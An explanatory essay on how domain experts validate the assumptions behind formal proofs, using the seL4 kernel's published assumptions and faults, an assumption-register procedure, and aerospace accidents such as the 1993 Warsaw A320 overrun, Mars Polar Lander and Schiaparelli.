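# How domain experts validate formal models against the real world

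## What a proof about a model leaves unproved

A formal model describes a system in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a computer can check claims about it. Engineers write such models of processors, network protocols, railway signals, aircraft controllers and operating systems. A model deliberately leaves out most of the real system. In an example from *What is a "Specification"?* (2021), an article on formal methods in the newsletter Computer Things, saving a record to a database takes eleven steps in the program but one in the model, because the other ten (logging, finding a connection and so on) are irrelevant to what the user needs.

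A specification is a formal statement of how the machine is to behave. For a function that picks the largest number from a set, the specification could be that the result belongs to the set and no number in the set is greater. This covers every finite set of numbers, which a handful of tests cannot do. For example, a program that wrongly returns the largest distance from zero will pass the test "given 1, 3 and 2, return 3", and testing reveals the mistake only when somebody tries a set like −5 and 2. A requirement, by contrast, is what people want to be true in the world once the machine is in use, such as that trains do not collide or that patients get the right dose.

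Engineers have two main ways to check a claim about a model. They can write a proof, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic, and programs called proof assistants can check every step. They can also use model checking, in which a program goes through all the states the model can reach and either finds that the claim holds in every one or prints a sequence of states that violates it.

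Both are forms of verification, which means showing that a claim follows from a model or that a program satisfies its specification. Validation means finding out whether the model is true of the real system and whether the requirement is the one people want. It needs a domain expert, someone who knows the system from practice, such as a pilot, a chip architect or a grid engineer, and who may never have read formal notation.

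### World, specification, requirement

The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave explain how the two jobs fit together in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), using the example of a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. The computer that controls the turnstile receives one signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the turnstile. It cannot detect an entry or make anyone insert a coin.

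So the computer has to prevent unpaid entries by preventing pushes, and whether that works depends on facts about turnstiles. Nobody can push a locked barrier or enter without pushing first, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one is through. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. From these facts Jackson and Zave derived the rule that the machine must lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the push that uses up the last coin. The rule mentions only signals that the computer sends or receives, so a programmer can implement it without knowing the facts about turnstiles.

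Write W for the facts about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The proof must establish

W, S ⊢ R

which reads "from W and S together, R follows". (Logicians, as it happens, call the symbol a turnstile. Jackson and Zave wrote E, for environment, in place of W.) S and R express wishes. W is supposed to be plain fact, true whatever the machine does, and observation could refute it: two pushes in a row without an entry between them would do. Each statement in W that the proof uses without proving it is an environment assumption.

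Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, told engineers to validate their description of the environment (W) "by careful study and by discussion with domain experts". He added that W has to describe the world as it will be after the machine is installed, and that new machines change traffic patterns, habits and skills. So an expert who knows the old world perfectly can still approve a W that turns out to be false.

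Some assumptions are also safer than others. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde separated assumptions that rest on natural law from those that only tend to hold, such as "nobody uses this handbrake below −50°". He put expectations about people, such as "the driver presses the accelerator when she wants to start", in a third group. People may need a written procedure or training to meet these expectations.

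### A vehicle that stops in time

A warehouse vehicle gives a case small enough to check by hand. W contains three statements:

- The vehicle never travels faster than 2 m/s.
- Its sensor reports any obstacle 1.5 m ahead.
- Its brakes slow it at 2 m/s² or more.

S is that the controller applies the brakes within 0.2 seconds of the sensor's report and keeps them on until the vehicle stops. R is that the vehicle never hits an obstacle.

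In 0.2 seconds at full speed, the vehicle covers 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m. Braking from speed v at a rate a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 4/4 = 1.0 m. The vehicle therefore stops within 1.4 m. The obstacle is 1.5 m away, so the proof succeeds with a margin of 10 cm.

After the floor is washed, the tyres grip the wet concrete less and the brakes slow the vehicle at only 1.25 m/s². Braking now takes 4/2.5 = 1.6 m, and the whole stop takes 2.0 m. The vehicle hits the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s, more than half its original speed. The proof that R follows from W and S is still correct, and a proof assistant would still accept it.

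The same algebra can help validate the model. The vehicle has 1.1 m left once the controller has reacted, so R needs a braking rate of at least 4/2.2, or about 1.82 m/s². A warehouse manager would struggle to judge whether the model is realistic, but can check whether braking ever falls below 1.82 m/s² by measuring stopping distances on a wet floor.

### The ways to be wrong

When a system with a valid proof fails its users, the fault lies in one or more of these places:

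- **W is false.** W contains a statement that does not hold, like the braking rate on the wet floor.
- **W omits something.** The stopping calculation treats an obstacle as a fixed point. A person walking toward the vehicle at 1 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 1.2 seconds that it needs to stop.
- **The machine does not satisfy S.** A busy processor delays the braking command to 0.4 seconds, and the vehicle needs 1.8 m.
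- **R is not what people want.** A vehicle that never leaves its charger hits nothing.

The proof itself can also be invalid, either because the proof assistant has a bug or because someone marked a step "accept this for now" and forgot to prove it. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) rates bugs in the proof checker as far rarer than every other cause of failure in verified code.

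If every statement in W is true and the machine satisfies S, then R is true, however much W leaves out. Omissions can still do harm, because a model's form carries assumptions that nobody wrote as sentences. If the model represents an obstacle by a single fixed distance, it has no state in which the obstacle moves, so a model checker can search every state without testing the case of a walking pedestrian. Omissions are also harder for a reviewer to spot than false statements, because there is no line to point to. Nor can anyone list everything a model should include, since, as Jackson observed, any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

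The missing fact can concern something that seems unrelated to the system, as one of van Lamsweerde's examples shows. An automatic handbrake releases when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. But the motor also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. Engineers who thought they only had to study brakes, motors and drivers would have had no reason to look into air conditioning.

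The same mistake can fit more than one of these categories. The wet floor could count as an omission, since W does not represent the state of the floor. Computer Things makes the same point about a well-known bug in binary search, a method of finding an item in a sorted list. Programmers had argued that the search was correct by assuming integers of unlimited size, but in many programming languages a large enough sum overflows. They could be said to have proved the wrong property or to have relied on a false assumption. A workable rule is to say that W is false if the fix is to remove a sentence, and that W omits something if the fix is to add one.

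### Why more proving does not help

Suppose the warehouse engineers distrust their result and spend another month on proofs. If W contradicted itself, R would follow from it, as any claim would, and the extra proofs might expose the fault by deriving both a claim and its opposite. But all of W, including the braking rate of 2 m/s², could be true of a dry warehouse. Everything that follows from W would be true there too, and a contradiction can't be true anywhere, so valid reasoning from W will never reach one. W is wrong about the real warehouse because there is water on the floor, and the engineers can't discover that by proving more from W.

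Further proofs can still give predictions to check, such as "from full speed the vehicle always stops within 1.4 m". A driver who has seen it slide farther can reject W immediately, but only because of that observation.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) begins with a false alarm. On the night of October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large force of Soviet missiles on the way. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, but nobody had included it in the model. Smith argued that a proof of the software would not have helped, because the specification would have been based on the same model.

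Smith divided the problem into two relationships, one between the program and the model and one between the model and the world. Logic has a precise theory of the first, but he wrote that there was no theory at all of the second. He wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since they prove that two formal descriptions agree. He gave the example of a program that must split a number C into A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification. If the number 1 is forbidden, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith granted that trying to construct a proof often exposes errors, because it forces people to spell out their model. He thought simulation was much weaker than it looks, because a simulator is built from the model, so running the program in it tests the program against the model and not against the world.

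The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification: the very idea* that people can verify algorithms by deduction because algorithms are logical structures. But a program running on a computer, he said, is part of a physical process, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical process will do. Ten computer scientists replied with a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They accused him of attacking a "straw man" because, they said, serious researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that he had not called verification useless, but objected to anyone pursuing it in the belief that it could guarantee a program's performance.

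The best reply came from the logician Jon Barwise in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, also in 1989. He wrote that program verification is applied mathematics and has the limits of all applied mathematics. There is usually no way to prove that a model fits the thing it models. People come to trust a model because its predictions keep succeeding, and with enough success the trust is justified. This seems right, and it answers Fetzer's pessimism, which would count equally against calculating the load on a bridge, but it doesn't solve the problem of the wet floor. Barwise himself thought that models of computers are unusually trustworthy because people understand the machines they build. He thought the users and surroundings are so much harder to model that the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Most of the doubt about a verified system is therefore about W.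 Even the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with some of the most thorough proofs in existence, state that assumptions about the physical world always remain and need validation by other means.

### Proofs about AI systems

Some proposals for AI safety offer guarantees that depend entirely on W. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a proof that an AI system's effects stay acceptable, or a bound on the probability that they don't. The proof is relative to a world model (W), a formal model of the environment in which the system acts, including physical processes and people. The paper's "safety specification" describes acceptable effects in the world, so it corresponds to R, not S. The paper answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions and that a world model at least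 makes them explicit. It also shows how quickly small errors add up. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 37% when ε is 0.1% and n is 1,000. The value of ε has to come from validation, and one of the higher levels on the paper's scale of world models requires a full audit by human domain experts.

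### The order of the work

Validation starts with a written list of everything the proof assumes, and seL4's list is a good example. Past failures in aircraft and spacecraft help show which assumptions to doubt. Quick mechanical tests of the model come next, because they remove blunders that would otherwise waste the experts' time. Domain experts then review what is left. The model must then be checked against records from running software and, wherever it describes something physical, against measurements. Models that AI systems helped write need all of these steps and some extra precautions. Only then can anyone decide how far to rely on the model and what to keep monitoring once the machine is in use.

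## Listing and auditing what the seL4 proofs assume

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. It decides which program may use which memory, so a fault in it can expose everything else on the machine. The seL4 kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. File systems, networking and device drivers run on top of seL4 as ordinary programs, and the kernel does little more than keep programs apart and let them communicate where the system's designer permits. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) lists autonomous aircraft and a line of mass-produced electric cars among the kernel's uses.

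seL4 is a good case to study because its developers publish a list of what their proofs assume, and because some of those assumptions turned out to be false.

### From security properties to machine code

The proofs form a chain, with three security properties at the top. Integrity means a program can't change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means it can't learn information without authorisation. Availability means it can't interfere with another program's access to memory and other resources. The developers proved these properties of an abstract specification, which describes what each kernel operation does but not how the code does it.

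The central proof, of functional correctness, shows that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows, so the security properties proved of the specification also hold for the code. At the lowest level, an automatic tool shows that the binary (the compiled machine code) behaves as the proof assumes the C code does. This removes the need to trust the compiler, which is far larger than the kernel and may interpret ambiguous C differently from the proof.

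The first functional correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Heiser explains that, as long as the assumptions hold, the proofs rule out whole classes of faults, including stack overflows, out-of-bounds array accesses and kernel crashes.

The verification boundary separates what a proof covers from what it assumes. In seL4, this boundary depends on the processor and the kernel's build settings. The proofs cover a kernel running on a single core. Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops the proofs, finished the functional correctness proof for MCS, a variant for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, in June 2026, but only for RISC-V processors. It finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026. An auditor who hears that a product "runs on verified seL4" should therefore ask which processor and settings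 it uses, and which proofs apply to that combination.

### The published list

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out seven assumptions in plain English, and two more about logic and the proof assistant. It says little about who should check them, and for most of them that should be someone other than a proof engineer.

The proof assumes that about 340 lines of **assembly code** in the Arm version are correct. These lines, written as individual processor instructions, mainly handle entering and leaving the kernel and accessing hardware directly. An engineer who knows the processor can check them against the manufacturer's manual. The seL4 developers review them by hand, and other research groups have shown that formal proofs about such code are possible.

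**Hardware.** The proof assumes that the processor works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it and that it runs within its operating conditions. seL4's binary proof links to formal descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets, but nothing guarantees that a given chip matches its description. The chip's designers can test whether it does on silicon. The finished product's designer has to check the operating conditions, such as temperature and supply voltage.

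**Caches and address translation.** A cache keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor. A translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent translations from the addresses programs use to physical ones. The proof leaves out both and assumes that the code managing them is correct and doesn't affect the kernel's behaviour. According to the notes that accompany the proof files in Klein's *arm/arm-hyp* (2021), the model leaves the results of most hardware operations open, so the proof has to hold whatever the hardware returns. For some other operations, the proof assumes that they change nothing the C code can observe. A specialist in the processor's memory system should spend the most time on these "no effect" assumptions, because a single exception makes one false.

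The seL4 proofs assume that about 1,200 lines of boot code have loaded the kernel into memory and put it in a consistent initial state. A firmware engineer can compare the memory map that this code uses with the actual board. In September 2026, Daniel Schwyn of the company Neutrality proposed moving most of the boot code's decisions into a separate program that gives the kernel a list of resources (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, 2026). That would make it easier to specify, and so to check, the state the kernel must start in.

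**Virtual memory.** The kernel uses virtual memory to separate programs, and the developers fully verified this use. But virtual memory can also affect how the kernel reads its own data. The developers listed the conditions under which this does no harm and proved that the kernel meets them. No computer checked that the list is complete, and the Foundation tells readers that they have to trust the developers on this. An outsider who knows the architecture could usefully review the list for missing conditions.

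**Direct memory access.** Network cards, disks and similar devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so a malfunctioning or misused device could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes such devices are absent or work correctly. Engineers can verify the driver that controls the device, or use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach.

Verifying a driver requires a model of the device. Michal Podhradsky of the company Galois described at the summit how his team verified an Ethernet driver against a model they had reconstructed from an Intel datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warned that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, and proposed extracting the model from the device's hardware design files instead. Murphy's method removes a source of error, but manufacturers rarely release those files, so few product teams can use it and the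 rest need to test their model against the device.

The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information could leak. The seL4 Foundation says it knows this assumption is false. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which don't include timing side channels.

### The cache fault of 2021

When a program gives up a block of memory, the kernel fills it with zeros before handing it on. The zeros may stay in a cache, so the kernel must also make the cache write them to main memory. On some Arm chips, the operation seL4 used wrote the zeros only as far as the level where the processor's instruction and data caches agree. A program that then read the block without using the cache got the old contents.

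In August 2021 Klein recorded this as issue 481, a "security and correctness bug", and updated the proofs to match the repaired code. The proofs had also held for the faulty code, because their model had no cache in which old data could differ from new. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) traces the fault to version 4.0.0. It rates the risk of exploitation as low because systems built on seL4 already avoid reusing memory across security boundaries.

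The project had a test for this behaviour, which writes a value to a block, deletes the block, maps the memory again and checks that it reads zero. In a forum thread, *Sel4test CACHEFLUSH0004 failure*, a user reports that on a 64-bit Arm machine every test in the suite passed except this one, which read back the old value. The same test had passed on every platform in the project's automated runs, but those results were evidence only about those platforms. Another participant concluded that the kernel relied on an assumption about caching that was false on the user's machine, and the change from the development version fixed the problem.

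Anyone following research on caches had a reason to look for such a fault years earlier. In *Cache Storage Channels*, Guanciale, Nemati, Baumann and colleagues (2016) studied what happens when software reaches the same physical memory through two addresses, one cached and one not. Reads through the two addresses can return different values. They used this mismatch to break the integrity of a hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine) that had a formal proof for ARMv7 processors. The proof used a model without caches, in which each memory location has only one value at a time. They also recovered a 128-bit encryption key from a protected service on a Raspberry Pi 2, and showed how to verify countermeasures with a model that includes caches. Attacks on other verified systems are one of the easiest sources of questions for an audit.

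### Faults in later releases

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), from July 2026, says that the release focused on validating assumptions and improving checks in unverified code. Together with the notes for version 13.0.0 and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), it allows a rough count of where faults occur. The three sets of notes list seven under the heading of security-relevant changes:

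| Release | Type of fault | Worst effect | In verified configurations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | Missing check on a virtual processor, multicore Arm | Crash | No |
| 13.0.0 | Cache operation on read-only memory, 64-bit Arm | Crash | No |
| 13.0.0 | Cleared memory not written out to main memory, Arm | Old data visible | Yes |
| 14.0.0 | Wrong bookkeeping for virtual processors, x86 | Crash | No |
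| 16.0.0 | Cache operation on unmapped memory, 32-bit Arm | Crash | Yes |
| 16.0.0 | Error path when starting a virtual machine, 64-bit x86 | Attacker's code runs in the kernel | No |
| 16.0.0 | Register not switched correctly between threads, Arm | One thread's value overwritten | Yes |

The three faults that reached verified configurations all concern caches or processor registers, where the proofs rely on assumptions. None of the seven faults is an error in C code that a proof covered. This is good evidence that the proofs prevent errors in the code they cover and that the remaining risk lies in their assumptions. However, the count includes only faults that somebody found and the developers classed as security-relevant.

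In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation reported a critical crash on 32-bit Arm that affected every earlier version, including verified configurations. This contradicts what many users believe verification guarantees. In March, Heiser had listed kernel crashes among the things the proofs rule out, provided their assumptions hold. His claim and the Foundation's report are both correct, because the proof assumes that cache operations work, and one could fail while the kernel was running. The 2024 release had already fixed a crash in a related cache operation on 64-bit processors. After finding one false assumption, auditors should check every other place where the code relies on the same kind of hardware operation.

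The register fault exposes a weakness in the published list. According to the release notes, the proofs assume that the kernel switches registers correctly, but none of the seven listed assumptions mentions this. It presumably belongs under "direct hardware accesses" in the entry on assembly. A reviewer could approve that entry without thinking about which registers the kernel saves when it switches between virtual machines.

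People found these faults in different ways. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre read the code that manages address translation and noticed instructions meant for one Arm processor running on another, whose manual doesn't document them. The developers concluded that the instructions had done no harm. New proofs exposed other errors. Alison Felizzi, and independently Ryan Barry while he was working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm, noticed that the kernel could undo changes to a virtual machine's timer. More proofs from the same assumptions would not have shown that an assumption was false, but when a proof is extended beyond the current verification boundary, people must examine previously unverified code.

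Version 17.0.0 followed later in 2026. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, its developers audited code in verified configurations that lies outside the scope of the proofs, and fixed problems in unverified configurations. The Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues, and advises users to upgrade because the release contains security-relevant changes. Teams that run a verified kernel still need its security updates, since the proofs don't cover all of its code.

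### Timing channels

Programs can leak information through timing even when the kernel separates their memory perfectly. Suppose a program holding a secret and a program trying to learn it take turns on one processor. The first program's activity affects what the caches contain, which affects how fast the second runs. The confidentiality proof can't exclude this, because a processor's instruction set, by design, doesn't specify how long instructions take.

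Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes an attempt to extend the proofs to cover timing. For each piece of hidden processor state, the kernel must be able either to divide it, so that each program has its own part, or to reset it on every switch and then wait until a fixed time before the next program starts. The kernel waits because the reset may take longer when there is more to clear.

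In earlier experiments, Qian Ge and colleagues found that common hardware doesn't allow this. The x86 and Arm processors they examined had no instruction for clearing many parts of the state, and some of those parts could not be switched off, so no kernel could close every channel. The UNSW group has since worked with ETH Zürich on an open RISC-V platform that has the missing instructions. The group is now proving that seL4 prevents timing leaks on hardware that meets a written list of requirements.

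Such a list is much easier for a domain expert to check than the original assumption. A chip architect can say whether one instruction clears every cache and buffer on the core, but not whether a formal model "captures all relevant information channels". An assumption that only the manufacturer could check is a good reason to change the design. The group also rejected a software workaround because verifying it would have required an accurate model of how each cache decides what to discard, which manufacturers are unlikely to provide.

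### What the manual promises

Programmers who build on seL4 read its reference manual rather than its abstract specification. A typical entry in the manual says that if certain conditions P hold before a kernel call, certain conditions Q will hold when it returns, which logicians write as {P} call {Q}. Sison reports that nobody has proved that the abstract specification satisfies the {P} call {Q} statements implied by the manual's English.

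This caused trouble when researchers verified part of Microkit, a set of tools for building systems on seL4. Their proof about its main message loop assumed such statements for the kernel calls it used, but the kernel proofs did not establish them. The call that waits for a signal is especially hard to reason about. After a program makes the call and stops, any number of other programs may use the kernel before one of them sends the signal. A proof has to show that nothing they do in the meantime disturbs what the waiting program relies on. Sison's group has almost finished the proofs for a few such calls and plans to extend them to others.

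This gap has caused no known bugs, but it means that two verified components may not form a verified system, because the second component's proof assumes something slightly different from what the first one's proof established. Application programmers are best placed to notice the mismatch, because they can say what they think a sentence in the manual guarantees.

### Bugs at the edges of other verified systems

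Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep several computers in agreement, as reported in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols themselves. The researchers then built tests aimed at these three areas, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. If a team has a week to test a verified system, these results are a strong argument for testing the connecting code.

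The two bugs in tools bear on assumptions that the seL4 Foundation lists separately, that higher-order logic is consistent and that the prover checks the proof correctly. Most of the proof chain uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which only a small core of code can create a theorem. Bugs elsewhere in the program can't produce a false theorem unless the core accepts it. A separate small program can also check the finished proofs. The step from C to machine code partly relies on the automatic solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which the Foundation concedes give less assurance. The Foundation advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the seven other assumptions first, and the faults in the table support that advice.

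### Attacks that failed

Attackers have also tested systems built on seL4. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), in which engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including an unmanned Boeing helicopter. They put seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer and ran older software inside a Linux virtual machine. DARPA's red team of professional attackers received full control of that virtual machine but could not break out into the rest of the computer. In 2021 DARPA invited visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON to steal a drone, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

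These trials tested real machines, so they could have exposed a false assumption that no proof would reveal. But a failed attack shows only that those attackers didn't find a way in within the time they had. The cache crash repaired in July 2026 was present in every earlier version for the affected 32-bit Arm configurations, including the versions current during both trials. According to the release notes, triggering it takes permissions that systems built with seL4's standard tools don't give to their components, which may explain why such a fault can stay harmless for years. The trials are therefore better evidence for a verified kernel combined with careful system design than for the kernel's individual assumptions.

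### An assumption register

seL4's public list is unusually honest, but a team that wants to rely on the kernel needs more than a list. It needs a register with five entries for each assumption: a statement, an owner, the evidence, a way of testing it, and what fails if it is false. The following procedure produces one.

1. **Collect the assumptions.** Search the proof files for axioms, unfinished proofs and operations that the model declares to have no effect. Add the build settings that the proofs require. Then list what the model has no way to represent, such as caches or time, because no search of the files will find those.
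2. **Rewrite each one so that an expert could contradict it.** "The hardware works correctly" gives a reviewer nothing to test. "After the kernel clears a block, every read returns zero, whether or not it goes through the cache" does, and it would have caught issue 481 on the right board. Split any entry that needs two different experts.
3. **Name an owner.** This should be one person with the knowledge and access to find out whether the statement is true. If nobody qualifies, record that.
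4. **Record the evidence with its date, version and hardware.** Evidence expires. seL4's developers once calculated the longest time that each kernel operation could take, but the analysis went stale when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take.
5. **Write down a test that could fail,** and run it on the hardware that will go into use.
6. **Trace the consequences.** A false assumption about timing affects only confidentiality, while a device that can overwrite the kernel invalidates every theorem. Owners should start with the assumptions that would do the most damage.

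If the warehouse vehicle's controller ran on seL4, part of its register might look like this:

| Statement | Owner | Evidence | Test | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel's build settings match a verified configuration | Release engineer | Comparison of settings files | Repeat the comparison automatically at every build | The proofs may not apply |
| Cleared memory reads as zero, cached or not | Board engineer | Test log for this board and kernel version | Run the cache tests on the production board | A program may see old data |
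| The network card writes only to its own buffers | Driver engineer | IOMMU settings | Direct the card to a forbidden address on a test bench | Every theorem about the kernel |
| Programs can't pass secrets through timing | Security architect | None; known to be false | Measure the leak between two test programs | Confidentiality, outside the modelled channels |
| The brakes slow the vehicle at 1.82 m/s² or more | Warehouse manager | Stopping distances on a wet floor | Repeat after changes to tyres or floor | The vehicle may hit an obstacle |

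The assumption known to be false stays in the register because somebody has to decide whether the product can tolerate it. This vehicle probably can, since a leaked secret won't cause a collision. The same false assumption could rule out the kernel for a machine that handles classified messages. The team should recheck the relevant entries whenever it changes the processor, upgrades the kernel or reads about a similar fault in another system.

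## False assumptions in aircraft and spacecraft software

Accident reports show how an entry in such a register can be false. In each of the five cases below, a rule in the software was safe only if a statement about the physical world, the hardware or the crew was true. In at least four of them, somebody already had evidence against that statement. A formal proof would have needed the same statements in W, although the investigators weren't judging proofs.

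### Warsaw, 1993: when is an aircraft on the ground?

After landing, an airliner slows down with its wheel brakes, its thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forward, and its ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift. Spoilers or reversers that opened in flight could bring the aircraft down, so the Airbus A320's software locked them until the aircraft had landed. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the software unlocked the spoilers if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. It unlocked the reversers only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

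Write G for "the aircraft is on the ground", C for "both shock absorbers are compressed" and V for "the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots". The spoiler rule needs W to contain two statements:

- (C or V) ⇒ G. If this is false, the spoilers can open in flight.
- G ⇒ (C or V). If this is false, the pilots can be on the runway without spoilers.

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 approached Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual advised. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the left wheels nine seconds and 755 m later. For those nine seconds the aircraft was on the ground while C and V were both false. The spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the pilots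 could not override them. The runway was covered in water, and the wheel brakes took about four more seconds to start working. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

The commission calculated that, at the braking rate the aircraft achieved, it would have needed about 310 m more to stop, less than half the distance it covered between its first and last wheels touching down. Even so, the commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the design as an influence on their actions. The crew had landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit when they could still have climbed away and tried again.

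Pilots knew that an aircraft banked against a crosswind lands on one side first. Lufthansa's manual allowed the extra 20 knots, and at that speed the wings still carried enough of the weight to keep the shock absorbers extended. Airbus allowed only 15 knots and, in its comments on the accident, warned against keeping the excess until touchdown. A reviewer could have asked a pilot to describe every landing in which the aircraft is on the runway but C and V are both false, and then tried those landings in a simulator. A test team checking only for spoilers opening in the air would have tested the other statement, which was true.

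### Mars Polar Lander, 1999: a signal from the legs

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, the day it was due to land. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. If a sensor indicated contact in two consecutive readings, the software registered a touchdown and would shut down the engines once the lander was below 40 m.

However, the sensors could also report contact when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a Special Review Board at JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, found from tests of the legs that most of these false signals lasted long enough for the software to accept them. The software kept the signal until the lander reached 40 m, and would then have switched off the engines. Falling from that height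 at an initial speed of about 13 m/s, under Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s², the lander would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 m/s, instead of the planned 2.4 m/s.

The board had little doubt that this was what happened, though it listed six other plausible causes. No flight data can confirm the board's explanation, because the project had saved money by leaving out the equipment to transmit data during the descent.

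Accounts differ on whether the specification or the code was at fault. The board wrote that the logic for ignoring early signals "was not properly implemented". According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the programmers had a requirement to ignore these signals, but it didn't describe them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that neither the software requirements nor the test plans included a check that brief false signals did no harm. Either way, engineers who had tested the legs knew about the signals, but the code didn't reflect that knowledge.

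Experts raised the right concern before the landing. After NASA lost a companion spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL specialists drew up a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a failure to its possible causes. It included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described the software and its testing to the specialists, who were left with no concerns. But the software didn't behave as its designers intended, and the specialists needed a test result rather than a description to discover this.

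Engineers had tested the unfolding of the lander's legs, but they didn't repeat the full test after correcting the wiring. They needed to unfold the legs with the flight software running and the lander wired as it would fly. The board concluded that the error survived because nobody had tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration.

### Schiaparelli, 2016: a lander below the surface of Mars

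Schiaparelli was a European spacecraft built to practise landing on Mars. It tracked its orientation by adding up rotations from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor that measures how fast the craft is turning. If the craft turned faster than the IMU could measure, the IMU set a flag. While the flag was set, the navigation software assumed the craft was turning at exactly the maximum rate the IMU could measure.

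*ExoMars 2016*, the European Space Agency's report on the loss (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), explains that engineers believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. If the maximum rate were 200 degrees per second, for example, a 15-millisecond flag would add 3 degrees to the computed angle, while a 0.8-second flag would add 160 degrees.

Schiaparelli's parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound on 19 October 2016, and the craft began to swing about 2.5 times a second. One swing exceeded the maximum rotation rate that its inertial measurement unit (IMU) could measure. The craft was swinging back and forth, but the software calculated its orientation as if it were turning steadily in one direction. The resulting orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

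Schiaparelli's radar altimeter correctly measured the distance to the ground along the craft's axis, and the software multiplied this by the cosine of the tilt to get the altitude. The software used a tilt of 165°, whose cosine is about −0.97, so it converted a distance of 3.7 km into an altitude of roughly −3.6 km. This was below the altitude at which it was designed to release the parachute, so it did. It then fired the braking thrusters for only three seconds, because the computed altitude and speed implied that the craft had almost no energy left to lose. Schiaparelli fell from 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

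A check had detected that the radar and the IMU disagreed. The designers had planned for such a disagreement, but they had considered only a faulty radar as the cause. Since the craft couldn't land without radar, they specified that the software should wait five seconds and then use the radar anyway. The software did so, and combined a correct distance from the radar with a wrong orientation derived from the IMU. Specialists who examined the software for the inquiry concluded that it had performed as expected, and had even reproduced an unrelated sign error from an incomplete requirement.

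NASA knew from wind-tunnel tests and earlier flights that a parachute opening at such speeds can pulse violently as its area grows and shrinks. The European model left out this pulsing, which the inquiry found was enough on its own to explain the fast rotation. When JPL engineers simulated Schiaparelli's parachute with their own model, the rotation rate exceeded the IMU's maximum in a substantial number of runs. Before the flight, one of the European team's simulations had shown that rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, but nobody investigated the worst combinations of conditions around that case.

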